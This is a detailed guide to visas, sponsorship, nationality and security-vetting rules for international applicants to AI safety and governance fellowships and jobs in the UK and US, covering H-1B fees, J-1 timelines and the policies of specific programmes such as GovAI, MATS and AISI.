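# Visas and work authorization for international applicants to AI safety and governance jobs

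## How work authorization and visa sponsorship operate in the UK and the US

Work authorization, usually called the right to work in the UK, is legal permission to do a given job in a given country. A person holds it through citizenship, settlement (permanent residence) or a visa. Many AI safety and governance jobs are in London, the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington, so applicants from elsewhere often need a visa before they can start. For most long-term jobs, that visa depends on sponsorship, meaning that an employer or approved body takes legal responsibility for the foreign worker's application. The rules can change within months, so applicants should have an immigration lawyer check their plans.

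Applicants may face four tests: permission to work, nationality, security vetting and location. Some posts have a nationality requirement, which limits them to citizens of certain countries, whatever visa a candidate has. Some require security vetting, a government background check that often depends on several years of residence in the country. The location test covers where the employer wants the work done and where it can lawfully pay someone to do it.

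A Brazilian engineer who moved to London last year to join a British spouse, for example, can work for almost any UK employer on her family visa, so a private lab can hire her without sponsorship. She cannot take a government post reserved for British citizens, and she might be ineligible for one that accepts Brazilians because she has not lived in the UK long enough for vetting. Her visa also gives her no right to work in an office in Berkeley. If the Berkeley organisation let her work from London, she would not need a US visa, but the organisation would need a lawful way to employer her in the UK. An offer of sponsorship addresses only permission to work, not the other three tests.

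### The UK: the Skilled Worker visa

The Skilled Worker visa is the main UK visa for a long-term job. The employer must first have a licence from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. Applicants can check the government's published list of licensed employers before applying. An eligible employer that is not on the list can apply for a licence when it finds someone it wants to hire. According to the 6 August 2026 version of the government's guidance *Skilled Worker visa*, a licence cost £611 for a small business or charity and £1,682 for a medium or large organisation, and a decision usually took around eight weeks. The wait and the record-keeping that a licence requires are more likely than the modest fee to deter a small research charity.

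A licensed employer then checks that the worker and the job meet the rules and issues a certificate of sponsorship. This is an electronic record with a reference number, and the worker must apply for the visa within three months of receiving it.

The job must also fall under an eligible four-digit occupation code. Codes that the government classes as "higher skilled", broadly those for graduate-level work, qualify. A "medium skilled" code generally qualifies only if the job is on the immigration salary list or the temporary shortage list, although people who got their first certificate before 22 July 2025 can still extend their visas. The code depends on the job's duties, so two jobs with similar titles can have different codes. Research and software engineering posts normally count as higher skilled. Administrative posts may not, so an employer that sponsors its researchers may not be able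 to sponsor everyone it wants to hire.

The employer must also pay at least £41,700 a year or the going rate, whichever is higher. The going rate is the minimum that the government sets for each occupation code. In the guidance's example, an application with a salary of £42,000 fails because the going rate for the occupation is £45,000.

Some applicants qualify at lower pay. A companion page of *Skilled Worker visa* (version of 12 August 2026) sets out the discounts. Each discount has a fixed minimum salary and a minimum percentage of the going rate, and the applicant's salary must meet both. The last column of the table below applies the discounts to a hypothetical occupation with a going rate of £50,000.

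| Applicant | Cash floor | Share of going rate | Minimum salary in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most applicants | £41,700 | 100% | £50,000 |
| New entrant: under 26, recent UK student, or in professional training | £33,400 | 70% | £35,000 |
| Postdoctoral researcher in a listed occupation | £33,400 | 70% | £35,000 |
| Holder of a relevant PhD in science, technology, engineering or maths (STEM) | £33,400 | 80% | £40,000 |
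| Holder of a relevant PhD in another subject | £37,500 | 90% | £45,000 |

The category for recent students covers people who hold a UK Student visa for study at bachelor's level or above, or a UK Graduate visa, and people who held one within the past two years. A 28-year-old who has just finished a master's degree in Toronto gets no discount from it. New entrants and postdoctoral researchers face a four-year limit on their total stay, which includes time already spent on a Graduate visa. Someone who has used two years of a Graduate visa can therefore work for only two more at the reduced rate.

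That limit does not apply to the PhD discounts, which have their own conditions. The job must be on a list of eligible occupations, and the employer must be able to confirm that the doctorate is relevant. If the doctorate is from overseas, Ecctis, the UK body that compares foreign qualifications, must also confirm that it is equivalent to a UK one. A political scientist moving into AI governance would come under the 90% rule, and a machine learning researcher would come under the 80% rule.

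Once the worker has the certificate, they apply for the visa. Two charges come on top of the application fee. The employer pays the Immigration Skills Charge, which since 16 December 2025 has been £1,320 a year for a medium or large sponsor and £480 a year for a small or charitable one. For a three-year certificate, that is £3,960 or £1,440, and the employer may not pass the charge on to the worker. The Home Office exempts some research occupations, so a lab may want to check the job's occupation code before budgeting for the charge. The worker pays the health surcharge, which gives access to the National Health Service. The adult rate has been £1,035 a year since February 2024, and it is due in advance for the whole length of the visa. A three-year visa therefore requires £3,105, and more if the worker brings a family. Some employers refund the surcharge. The government has raised both rates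 sharply in recent years, so they are worth confirming on gov.uk shortly before applying.

There is no quota. If the employer has a licence and the job meets the skill and salary rules, the employer and the applicant can predict the result fairly well before they begin.

### The US: the H-1B visa and its quota

The H-1B, the main US visa for graduate-level jobs, offers much less certainty. The employer has to petition US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The job must be in a "specialty occupation", which typically means one that requires specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree (IANS, *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee*, 2026). The employer must also attest to the Department of Labor that it will pay at least the prevailing wage for the occupation and area. USCIS generally grants the visa for up to three years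 and can extend it to six (Ramesh, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, 2026). Government fees used to total about $2,000 to $5,000 per petition (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

For most employers, the main obstacle is the annual cap on new H-1B visas. Federal law provides 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US institutions. Demand has far exceeded the cap, so an employer must first register its candidate in March. If USCIS selects the registration, the employer can file the full petition from April, and the worker can start no earlier than 1 October, when the US fiscal year begins.

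Until 2026 USCIS chose among registrations at random. A rule that took effect on 27 February 2026, the date given by the law firm Foley & Lardner, replaced the even draw with one that favours higher pay. The government divides wages in each occupation and area into four levels. A registration at Level IV, the highest, goes into the draw four times, one at Level III three times, one at Level II twice and one at Level I once. National Law Review's *H-1B Program Update* (2026) gives the chances that DHS projected:

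| Wage level | Entries in the draw | Projected chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 15.29% |
| II | 2 | 30.58% |
| III | 3 | 45.87% |
| IV | 4 | 61.16% |

The average chance of selection under the random draw had been 29.59%. The new percentages are approximations because they are exact multiples of the lowest one. USCIS can select each person only once, so each extra entry adds less to the chance of selection, and the real gap between the levels should be somewhat smaller. The draw does not consider a candidate's research record, and the wage level compares the offer with pay for the same occupation in the same area. A frontier AI company that pays Bay Area engineers at Level IV therefore has about twice the chance of a nearby nonprofit that offers Level II pay for similar work. An employer cannot change the level after the draw, because the later petition must match the level given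 at registration. If a job has several worksites, the lowest applicable level counts.

### Employers outside the quota

Employers exempt from the H-1B cap can hire on the visa at any time of year, without a lottery. They are universities, nonprofits affiliated with universities, nonprofit research organisations and government research bodies. Many AI safety groups are nonprofits, but charitable tax status alone does not make them exempt. They must also qualify through their research or a university affiliation.

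Under a DHS regulation in force since January 2025, a nonprofit can be exempt from the H-1B cap if research is a "fundamental activity" of the organisation. A nonprofit lab that publishes technical work on AI systems has a good case, but a group that mainly lobbies Congress, makes grants or runs training courses has a weak one, even if some of its staff write papers. Such a group can also qualify through affiliation with a university, but this requires a formal agreement and an active working relationship on research or education, not just a professor on its advisory board. The employer has to document its claim in the petition, and USCIS decides. An applicant can save time by asking a nonprofit whether USCIS has already approved a cap-exempt petition from it.

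Someone who enters the US on a cap-exempt H-1B must normally go through the quota if they later move to an ordinary company. For example, a researcher who leaves a university for an AI company would normally have to enter the March draw.

### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer had paid $100,000. It took effect about 36 hours later. The American Institute of Physics, a federation of scientific societies, keeps a dated account of what followed in *Visa and immigration policy*. At first the fee seemed to cover every new petition. On 20 October USCIS limited it to new petitions for people outside the United States, which exempted foreign students already in the country who were changing to H-1B status. Raymond reported that few employers paid the fee.

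Whether the fee applied to cap-exempt employers is less certain. An article in National Law Review stated that it did not. But the Association of American Universities joined the US Chamber of Commerce in suing over the fee, arguing that it would significantly harm universities as well as businesses, and AIP's summary of the USCIS guidance mentions no such exemption. A university or research nonprofit hiring from abroad therefore cannot assume it was exempt.

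The courts disagreed about whether the president could impose the fee. On 23 December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell, in Washington, rejected the challenge from the Chamber and the universities. Fortune (2025) reported the decision as a setback for US technology companies. Howell relied on a statute that lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners whose admission would harm US interests, and did not weigh the competing economic evidence about the visa. The Chamber appealed.

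Judge Leo Sorokin, in Massachusetts, reached the opposite conclusion on 8 June 2026, in a suit by 20 states. He held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised, and annulled the agency policies implementing it. By 12 June the order was on hold while an appeals court considered the government's request for a stay, and the University of Michigan International Center (2026) warned that USCIS could require the fee again in the meantime. On 24 July the appeals court in Boston refused the stay, so Sorokin's ruling stood while the appeal continued.

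Trump nevertheless extended the proclamation on 18 September 2026, to 21 September 2027. On 30 September Judge Haywood Gilliam, in California, issued a preliminary injunction against enforcing either version. He found that the agencies had skipped the public notice and comment that federal law requires, and had failed to consider alternatives or the interests of the people affected. The Justice Action Center, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, says Gilliam did not decide whether the fee was a tax and did not block the proclamation itself.

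Sorokin's ruling would be the harder of the two orders for the government to get around, because only Congress can supply the missing authority to tax. The government could fix the problem in the other order, a missing comment period, by holding one. A reversal of Sorokin's ruling on appeal would therefore matter more. As of AIP's update of 23 November 2026, DHS had suspended the fee pending further proceedings. An employer can for now petition for someone abroad without paying $100,000, but it has no assurance about the following year.

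### The proposed $103,265 fee

DHS has meanwhile tried a different legal basis. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposed rule published on 25 August, would add $103,265 to the existing fees for every petition under the quota. DHS says this would recover the cost of running the immigration system, including the work of the departments of Justice, State and Labor. It expects to collect about $8.8 billion a year, assuming that employers still fill all 85,000 places. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in comments listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project that the fee would sharply reduce demand and could leave part of the quota unused.

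The proposal is harsher than the proclamation for people already in the US, because the fee would apply whether the worker is abroad or changing status inside the country (Cardman, 2026, *$103,265 Fee Planned for All Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*). A foreign student at Stanford or Georgetown, to whom the 2025 fee did not apply, would now cost a new employer over $100,000. People who already hold H-1B status are better placed, because the fee would not apply to extensions or to moves from one H-1B employer to another, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

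Cap-exempt employers would pay nothing. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, lists certain nonprofit research organisations, government research organisations and institutions of higher education among them. If the rule takes effect, an AI safety nonprofit that counts as a research organisation would therefore save $103,265 per hire, as well as avoiding the lottery.

The comment period ended on 24 September 2026, and AIP still described the fee as a proposal on 23 November. If DHS finalises it in time, Ogletree Deakins expects it to apply to quota petitions filed in 2027 for candidates whom employers register that March. AIP expects lawsuits. Federal law allows immigration fees that recover the cost of providing immigration services, and DHS has long used them to subsidise free services such as asylum applications, but charging one group of employers for the work of several other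 departments goes well beyond that practice. Employers planning a quota hire for October 2027 need to budget both with and without the fee.

### Why a permanent post may come with sponsorship and a four-month post may not

Most of the work and expense of sponsorship comes before the first day of employment, and it is much the same for a short contract as for a long one. An employer can absorb a UK licence fee, some legal advice and a wait of a few months over a three-year job, but a four-month project leaves little time to recover the money and time spent. If the organisation has no licence yet, processing the application alone takes eight weeks, half the length of the project. Short placements also fit the salary rule poorly. The £41,700 minimum is an annual rate, equivalent to £13,900 over four months, and it applies to salaried jobs with an eligible occupation code, whereas many short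 placements pay a stipend to someone who is there to learn.

In the US, the quota timetable usually rules out a short post. An organisation that decides in November to bring someone over from February to May would have to register the person for a quota place in March, and the earliest start would be October. DHS's projection implies that about seven in ten registrations at Level II pay fail. An employer making a permanent hire can let the person start work from abroad and register them again the following March, but a four-month project would be over by then. The proposed $103,265 fee would put short posts at a further disadvantage, since it comes to about $2,900 a month over three years and about $25,800 a month over four months.

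A cap-exempt employer isn't subject to the H-1B lottery or the October start date, but it still has to prepare a full petition, even to hire someone for a few months. Short programmes therefore tend to use the J-1 exchange visa, the B-1 business visitor visa or the UK's temporary work visas instead, or accept only people who already have work authorization.

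## Fellowships: which sponsor visas, which require existing work rights, and which allow remote work

Many people enter AI safety and governance work through a fellowship, a funded research placement that usually lasts three to six months. Three well-known programmes have different policies on visas and remote work. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, sponsors UK visas but wants its fellows in London. MATS, a research training programme with offices in Berkeley and London, arranges US visas and lets some fellows work from home.

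### Anthropic: no visas, and remote work in three countries only

The Anthropic Fellows Program funds four months of full-time safety research. In its advert for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said it could not sponsor visas. Fellows had to already have, or independently obtain, full-time work authorization in the US, the UK or Canada, and be in that country during the programme.

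Anthropic also accepted remote fellows, but only within the same three countries, so a programmer in Nairobi with no right to work in any of them could not take part from home. A permanent resident of Canada could take part from Toronto, even though the shared workspaces are in Berkeley and London. A British citizen living in Berlin would have had to move back to the UK for the four months. The full-time requirement also excluded some people already in these countries, such as students in London whose visas limited them to 20 hours of work a week during term.

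These terms apply only to the fellowship. Anthropic does sponsor visas for permanent staff, and over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. A foreign applicant who can arrange four months of work authorization some other way may therefore get sponsorship afterwards for a permanent job.

USC Viterbi's careers notice of 1 September, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), gives January 2027 as the expected start of the next cohort but does not mention visas. Applicants should check the visa paragraph in the advert for their own cohort.

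### GovAI: a UK visa for three months in London

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027 and pays £12,000 plus travel support. GovAI can sponsor three-month temporary work visas. The fellowship is full-time and in person, although GovAI sometimes makes accommodations for exceptional senior candidates.

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* has the same visa terms. It takes people from operations, communications and policy engagement, including some whose permanent jobs might not qualify for a Skilled Worker visa. Applications for both winter tracks have closed. GovAI's *Open positions* lists the next London cohort as running from 7 June to 27 August 2027, and applications for its research track have also closed.

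GovAI does not name the visa it uses, but the most likely route is Government Authorised Exchange (GAE), a temporary visa for work experience, training, research and fellowships. LASR Labs, a London research programme of almost the same length, says it uses GAE. The UK government's *Types of licence* also lists a charity worker route, but that is for unpaid workers, and GovAI pays a salary.

Under the Home Office guidance *Sponsor a GAE worker* (2026), a researcher or fellow must come through an approved exchange scheme and can stay for up to two years, depending on the scheme. Often the host does not run the scheme, and a separate body holds the licence and issues the certificate of sponsorship. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, runs one group of schemes. Its *Licensed sponsoring organisations for Temporary Work visa schemes*, last updated on 8 June 2026, includes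 the Alan Turing Institute but not GovAI. If GovAI uses GAE, it probably goes through another scheme. A successful applicant should ask who will issue the certificate and how long that takes, because the visa application cannot start without the certificate.

GovAI also warns fellows that they will need to stay in the country where they apply for some time during the application process. For example, a Kenyan student who applies from Germany would need to stay in Germany for that time.

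### MATS: US visas, and some remote places

The next MATS cohort runs for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Fellows receive $1,600 a week, plus housing and travel. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme provides J-1 exchange visas to participants from outside the US. It offers no visa support for its London office.

MATS says it can probably accommodate people in London if they have trouble getting a US visa, but this helps only those who already have permission to do the fellowship in the UK or can get it themselves. An engineer in Bangalore who has no UK status and cannot get a US consular appointment in time would have to ask to work remotely.

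MATS decides on remote work case by case. According to its FAQ, the decision depends mainly on the mentor, and many mentors are open to it, but in its Winter 2027 call for applications MATS describes it as an option for exceptional candidates. It would be unwise to accept a place assuming that remote work will be available later. Unlike Anthropic, MATS does not publish a list of countries for remote fellows. It treats the stipend as a private grant, on which fellows may owe tax where they live. This probably makes it easier to support people in many countries.

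When MATS advertised its summer 2026 cohort, it reported that all nationalities are eligible and roughly half of fellows are international. Foreign applicants therefore have a real chance of a place, but it is unclear how many of these fellows needed a visa, since "international" could include foreign citizens who already live in the US and people who take part remotely.

MATS also cannot guarantee that a consulate will issue the visa. A presidential proclamation in December 2025 suspended J-1 visas for citizens of a few dozen countries, including Nigeria. Applicants should check whether the suspension still covers their country before planning to attend in Berkeley.

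### How the J-1 works

The J-1 process begins with a programme sponsor, an organisation that the US State Department has designated to run exchanges. A fellowship host that is not a sponsor can make an agreement with one, and the two then choose a J-1 category that fits the position, according to the department's *Hosting STEM Exchange Visitors*. Eligibility for the Research Scholar category depends on the participant, the research site, the sponsor and the source of funding, according to the American Immigration Council's *Practice Pointer* (2026).

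The sponsor then issues Form DS-2019, a certificate of eligibility, which the fellow uses to apply for the visa at a US embassy or consulate. The Wilson Center's *J-1 Visa Information* states that the center supplies the form to its fellows, who are responsible for the application. Applicants must attend an interview in person and cannot obtain the visa from inside the US, according to Berkeley Lab's *Applying for a Visa*.

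IREX is a nonprofit that sponsors J-1 researchers for other organisations. Its *Application Process for Visiting Scholar Visa Sponsorship* recommends starting the process at least six weeks before the research begins. Berkeley Lab allows a month for its own paperwork and warns that the visa can then take from a week to several months. MATS sends offers in early to mid-November for a 19 January start, which leaves nine to eleven weeks. That is enough time if the consulate has a short queue, but a fellow who has to wait several months would miss the start.

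The J-1 category limits how long a fellow can stay. Berkeley Lab gives a maximum of six months for a Short-Term Scholar and five years for a Research Scholar. MATS offers some fellows an extension of 6 to 12 months after the first 12 weeks. Even the shorter extension brings the total to almost nine months, which exceeds the Short-Term Scholar limit. Someone who hopes to extend in Berkeley should ask about the category before the sponsor issues the form.

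A J-1 also limits part-time and remote work. MATS requires J-1 fellows to take part full-time, although it sometimes lets other fellows work 20 hours a week. IREX requires in-person collaboration at least three days a week in the programmes it sponsors, according to its *J-1 Visa Frequently Asked Questions*.

Some J-1 holders must spend a total of two years in their home country after their program before they can get an H-1B visa or US permanent residence. This home-residence rule covers people whose exchange received US or home-government funding, people whose field is on the State Department's skills list for their country, and doctors who came for medical training. In December 2024 the department removed China, India, Brazil and other countries from the skills list, so the rule normally wouldn't cover a privately funded fellow from one of those countries. People it does cover can apply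 for a waiver, but a decision may take months. Anyone who hopes to move from a fellowship to a permanent job in the Bay Area should find out whether the rule will apply before accepting a J-1.

### Why a visitor visa is a poor substitute

MATS used to have foreign scholars enter as visitors. For its summer 2023 cohort, it told them to apply for a B-1 business visitor visa or use the Visa Waiver Program, which lets citizens of certain countries stay for up to 90 days without a visa. One applicant that year was told at a visitor visa interview to submit J-1 documents, and had to ask the organisers for a DS-2019.

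The applicant advised others to emphasise training over research at the interview. This is risky because a person can become permanently ineligible for a US visa if a consular officer decides they misrepresented the purpose of their trip. It is safer to agree on the visa category with the programme beforehand and describe the work accurately.

A 12-week fellowship fits within the 90 days of the visa waiver, and using the waiver avoids delays at a slow consulate. But Berkeley Lab's *Visa waiver information* says that people who enter this way may not receive a salary, extend their stay or change to another immigration status inside the US. A fellow who entered on the waiver and then won a six-month extension would have to leave and apply for a suitable visa from abroad.

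### The 2026 dispute over fixed stays

The US admits J-1 visitors and foreign students for "duration of status", so they can stay as long as their programme continues and they follow its conditions. On 17 July 2026 DHS published a rule to replace this with a fixed period. According to *Final Rule on F, J, and I Nonimmigrant Visas Duration of Status*, the period would end with the programme and generally last no more than four years. Visitors and students would then have a short time to leave or seek an extension. Anyone who needed longer would have to apply to USCIS.

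Education groups and unions sued in August. Judge F. Dennis Saylor, in Massachusetts, blocked the rule on 14 September, the day before it would have taken effect, and struck it down on 16 November. NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators that helped bring the case, reports that he mainly faulted DHS for not adequately considering the use of its existing system for tracking students and exchange visitors, and for exceeding its legal authority with the limits on changing programmes. Rahman (2026), in *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*, also reported that the ruling stops the restrictions from taking effect. The government can appeal, but as of 16 November the old system remained in force.

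The fixed end date could cause problems for MATS fellows, although the four-year limit would rarely affect them. If a fellow's DS-2019 ends on 10 April 2027 and MATS then offers a six-month extension, the sponsor can currently issue a new form with a later date, as long as the J-1 category allows it. Under the DHS rule, the fellow would also have had to apply to USCIS for permission to stay. This would have affected many people, because MATS says that about 75% of its fellows continue into the extension. A sponsor could reduce the problem by putting a later end date on the first form, but MATS chooses fellows for the extension partly based on how strong their research project is, so it may not know in January who will stay.

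If an appeals court revives the rule, a fellow could still do the extension remotely with the mentor's endorsement, or in London if they have permission to work there.

The ruling does not cover a separate State Department proposal of 30 July 2026, which would change the timelines for J-1 extensions and widen the grounds for sponsors to terminate a visitor's programme. The comment period closed on 28 September.

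### Other programmes

An organisation's policy may differ between cities. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* has the same dates as the London fellowship but accepts only people who already have the right to work in the US. The table compares it with Astra, a Berkeley fellowship (Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*), and LASR Labs' Winter 2027 programme.

| Programme | Visa policy | Where fellows work |
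|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Washington, January to April 2027 | No sponsorship; US work authorization required | In person |
| Constellation, Astra, September 2026 to February 2027 | Supports the J-1, and work on a student visa with the university's approval | In person in Berkeley; London hub for UK-based fellows; remote in rare cases |
| LASR Labs, London, January to April 2027 | Support for a GAE visa | In person |

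Astra is useful for foreign students already in the US, who can often work in their field during their studies or through Optional Practical Training (OPT). But Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists several mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI as taking part through their own companies' fellowships, which have different terms. An applicant who needs a J-1 and wants to work with one of these mentors should check which programme would make the offer. Constellation also runs the Berkeley workspace for Anthropic's fellows, so people working there may have come under different visa policies.

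OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and fellows can work in that workspace or remotely. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) gives no visa policy and refers applicants to the application form for eligibility. Anthropic limits its remote option to certain countries, and OpenAI may do the same, so applicants should ask where fellows can live.

"Visa support" can also mean less than sponsorship. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in the UK, says in a 2025 guide that it offers help and money towards entry but that fellows are solely responsible for getting the documents. Before accepting such an offer, an applicant should ask whether anyone will issue a certificate of sponsorship or a DS-2019.

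### A visa calendar for GovAI's January 2027 cohort

GovAI said it expected to send final decisions in October 2026. The calendar below starts from a late offer, on 30 October, and allows three weeks for the certificate of sponsorship, one week to apply and attend a visa appointment, and three weeks for a decision, which is the Home Office's usual standard for work visa applications from abroad. GovAI does not publish these intermediate dates, and local waits vary.

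| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | GovAI makes the offer |
| 20 November | The sponsor issues the certificate |
| 27 November | The fellow attends the visa appointment |
| 18 December | The Home Office makes its decision |
| 16 January 2027 | The fellow travels to London |
| 18 January | The fellowship begins |

This leaves about four weeks to spare, but the Christmas holidays can lengthen a delay. If the certificate arrives three weeks late, on 11 December, the appointment moves to 18 December. With the public holidays, the fifteen working days then end on 13 January, which leaves the fellow only a few days to book a flight. The last workable appointment is around 22 December, which would bring a decision on Friday 15 January. Even a minor request for another document would then make the fellow late.

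GovAI's adverts do not specify how late a fellow may arrive. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a research proposal, so someone who arrived a few days late could probably catch up. A fellow still waiting on 1 February would have missed both weeks and have less than ten weeks left in an in-person programme. By then GovAI might well withdraw the place or ask the fellow to join a later cohort.

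A paid priority service, if the visa centre offers one, can save some time. GovAI also invites applicants to get in touch if they need a decision by a particular date. An offer on 2 October instead of 30 October would double the time to spare.

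## Permanent jobs: what UK and US employers require

Employers have more time to recover the cost of sponsoring a permanent hire, but many still sponsor only some jobs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has the most complicated rules. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so applicants may face nationality and vetting requirements that private employers rarely impose.

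### Nationality rules at AISI

AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page on 23 November 2026. Applicants for non-technical roles must meet the civil service nationality rules. The page listed no open technical roles that day, but AISI was still inviting people of any nationality to get in touch through its cyber team's *Expression of Interest*.

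The Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, last updated on 8 August 2023, sets out the civil service rules. Departments generally cannot employ an "alien", meaning anyone who is not a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen or a British protected person. There are exceptions for Europeans with status under the EU Settlement Scheme, some Turkish workers, and people with a certificate from the department. To issue a certificate for one person, the department must show that no suitably qualified UK national is available or that the person has exceptional qualifications or experience. A certificate lasts five years, and the department can issue another if the conditions still apply. AISI probably uses certificates to hire Brazilian or American researchers, in which case their appointments would be conditional.

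The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* guidance says that about 75% of civil service posts are open to Commonwealth and European citizens. The government reserves the rest for UK nationals, often because the work involves intelligence or national security.

AISI's adverts have not always matched its careers page. The *Research Scientist* advert, open in late April 2026, was for a technical job but listed the standard civil service nationality groups and said DSIT could not sponsor visas "through this campaign". The *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert, with a deadline of 30 August 2026, encouraged people of any nationality to apply. The July 2026 advert for *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*, a non-technical job, contained both the standard list and the invitation to any nationality, along with leftover drafting notes.

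Some of these differences may come from DSIT's standard text, but an applicant cannot tell which version is a mistake. Applicants are safest assuming that a post's own advert applies until AISI says otherwise in writing. Job titles are not a reliable guide either. AISI's *Workplace Technology Engineer* advert, open in May 2026, asked for Python or JavaScript but had the standard nationality list and offered no sponsorship.

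### Vetting levels and years of residence

The minimum periods of residence below are from AISI's careers page of 23 November 2026. The government's guidance *National security vetting*, updated on 23 September 2024, describes the checks at each level but gives no minimum period.

| Level | Typical reason for it | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Any access to government assets | None given |
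| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Access to information or sites of value to terrorists | 2 years or more, recent |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET material | 2 years or more, recent |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | 10 years or more |

Every civil servant needs BPSS, a pre-employment check of identity, right to work, job history and criminal record. The other levels are forms of national security vetting, which not all AISI roles require.

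The August advert for a technical programme manager said SC applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, compared with two or more on the careers page in November. AISI may have relaxed its practice in between, or the post may have been stricter than most. Both figures are described as the norm, so someone with three years of residence has reason to ask before ruling the job out.

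A high vetting level can also exclude people whom the nationality policy would allow. AISI's *Technical Engagement Lead* job, advertised in 2025, was open only to people who could meet the DV criteria, which the advert described as "largely restricted to UK nationals". Some adverts for technical jobs require only BPSS but state a strong preference for people eligible for CTC. A newcomer to the UK can apply for these jobs but may lose out to an equally good candidate who has lived there longer.

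### Three applicants to AISI

**A Brazilian engineer in São Paulo** wants to build AI evaluations. Under the November careers policy, AISI could hire her for a technical role and sponsor her visa, but the April research scientist advert would have excluded her. She has never lived in the UK, so she should look for a post that needs only BPSS.

AISI's base salary at its two lowest technical levels may be too low for a Skilled Worker visa. AISI pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and the visa rules generally count only guaranteed basic pay. In the November expression of interest, the base at the lowest level is £40,850, below the general minimum of £41,700. At the next level it is £48,540, which is enough for a researcher but below the £54,700 going rate for programmers. AISI does sponsor technical staff, so it may have a solution, but she should ask which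 occupation code it would use and whether the allowance counts.

**An Indian policy analyst in Delhi** meets the nationality rule for any non-reserved post because India is in the Commonwealth, but he has no permission to work in the UK. The nationality rule comes from the law on employing aliens, which does not treat Commonwealth citizens as aliens. Immigration law is separate, and for decades it has required most Commonwealth citizens to have permission to live and work in the UK. AISI's *Strategy Lead* advert, open in late March 2026, accepted Commonwealth nationals only if they already had the right to work in the UK. It offered no sponsorship and required SC clearance.

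His chances would be better if he had studied in London and now held a Graduate visa. He could then take a non-technical post without sponsorship, provided he had lived in the UK long enough for any vetting, but he would need a plan for when the visa expired. The Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate leadership programme, is not an easy alternative because, according to its *Nationality Requirements*, the starting salary is too low for new Skilled Worker sponsorship.

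**A US policy analyst in London** has lived there for six years and can work for almost any employer because she is married to a British citizen. She meets the residence figures for SC but fails the nationality rule, because marriage to a UK national does not generally make someone eligible. If she were also an Irish citizen, she could apply for non-reserved posts.

Indefinite leave to remain, the UK's permanent residence status, might not help an American applicant. AISI's careers page lists it among the ways to meet the requirement, but a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office* describes that route as one for Commonwealth or European nationals. An American with indefinite leave should ask AISI to confirm her eligibility before applying. She also has reason to ask about a certificate, because the July adviser advert invited people of any nationality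 to apply.

The location requirement is easier to meet. In its 2026 adverts, AISI generally asked staff to spend 40–60% of their time in the office, and it also offers places in government offices in cities such as Edinburgh and Bristol. It allows occasional remote work abroad, but someone could not do the job permanently from Delhi.

### GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

GovAI is not part of the civil service, so its policy is simpler. According to its *Research Fellow* page, it can sponsor visas in the UK, but in the US it can do so only in exceptional cases and often cannot support a petition at all. A repost of the advert gives the application deadline as 16 August 2026. The contracts last two years and may be renewed, so the posts are long-term but not strictly permanent.

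GovAI typically prefers research fellows to be in London or Washington but considers people elsewhere. For a foreign researcher without US work authorization, London is much more realistic than Washington. Fellows there typically earn £84,000 to £103,500, well above the Skilled Worker visa minimum for research or policy work.

Operations staff can get sponsorship too. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager* advert, with a deadline of 4 October 2026, offered UK sponsorship and strongly preferred people who could work in the London office, but was open to exceptional remote candidates. Its *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* advert, which closed a week earlier, also offered sponsorship but required the manager to be in London from January to April and from June to August. Applicants should check that an advert is current, because GovAI's older *Policy Team Project Manager* advert lists its offices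 as being in Oxford.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme AI and biological risks, decides on sponsorship post by post. Its *Strategic Communications Lead* (2026) advert, posted on 1 May with a salary of £80,000 to £90,000, said CLTR might be able to sponsor a visa. Its *Operations Associate* advert, posted on 23 June at about £55,000, required applicants to be eligible to work in the UK and ruled out sponsorship. The *Communications Associate* (2026) advert, at £55,000, did not mention visas.

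Most CLTR posts also require regular time in London. In both communications adverts, CLTR expected two to three days a week in the office, including Mondays. In its June 2026 *Strategic Partnerships and Philanthropy Manager* advert, it asked only for Mondays. CLTR considers fully remote work for some posts, but usually only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time.

### Can CLTR sponsor someone on £55,000?

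The advert for the communications associate job leaves open whether the role qualifies for visa sponsorship. Its £55,000 salary is above the general minimum of £41,700, so eligibility depends on the occupation code.

The going rates in *Immigration Rules Appendix Skilled Occupations* are for a 37.5-hour week, and employers must adjust them for longer or shorter hours. The communications advert does not give weekly hours, but CLTR's *Biosecurity Fellowship Manager* advert, posted on 22 July 2026, defines full-time as 40 hours. The table therefore shows rates for both 37.5 and 40 hours. The occupation codes are plausible matches for think tank work, but CLTR has not confirmed them.

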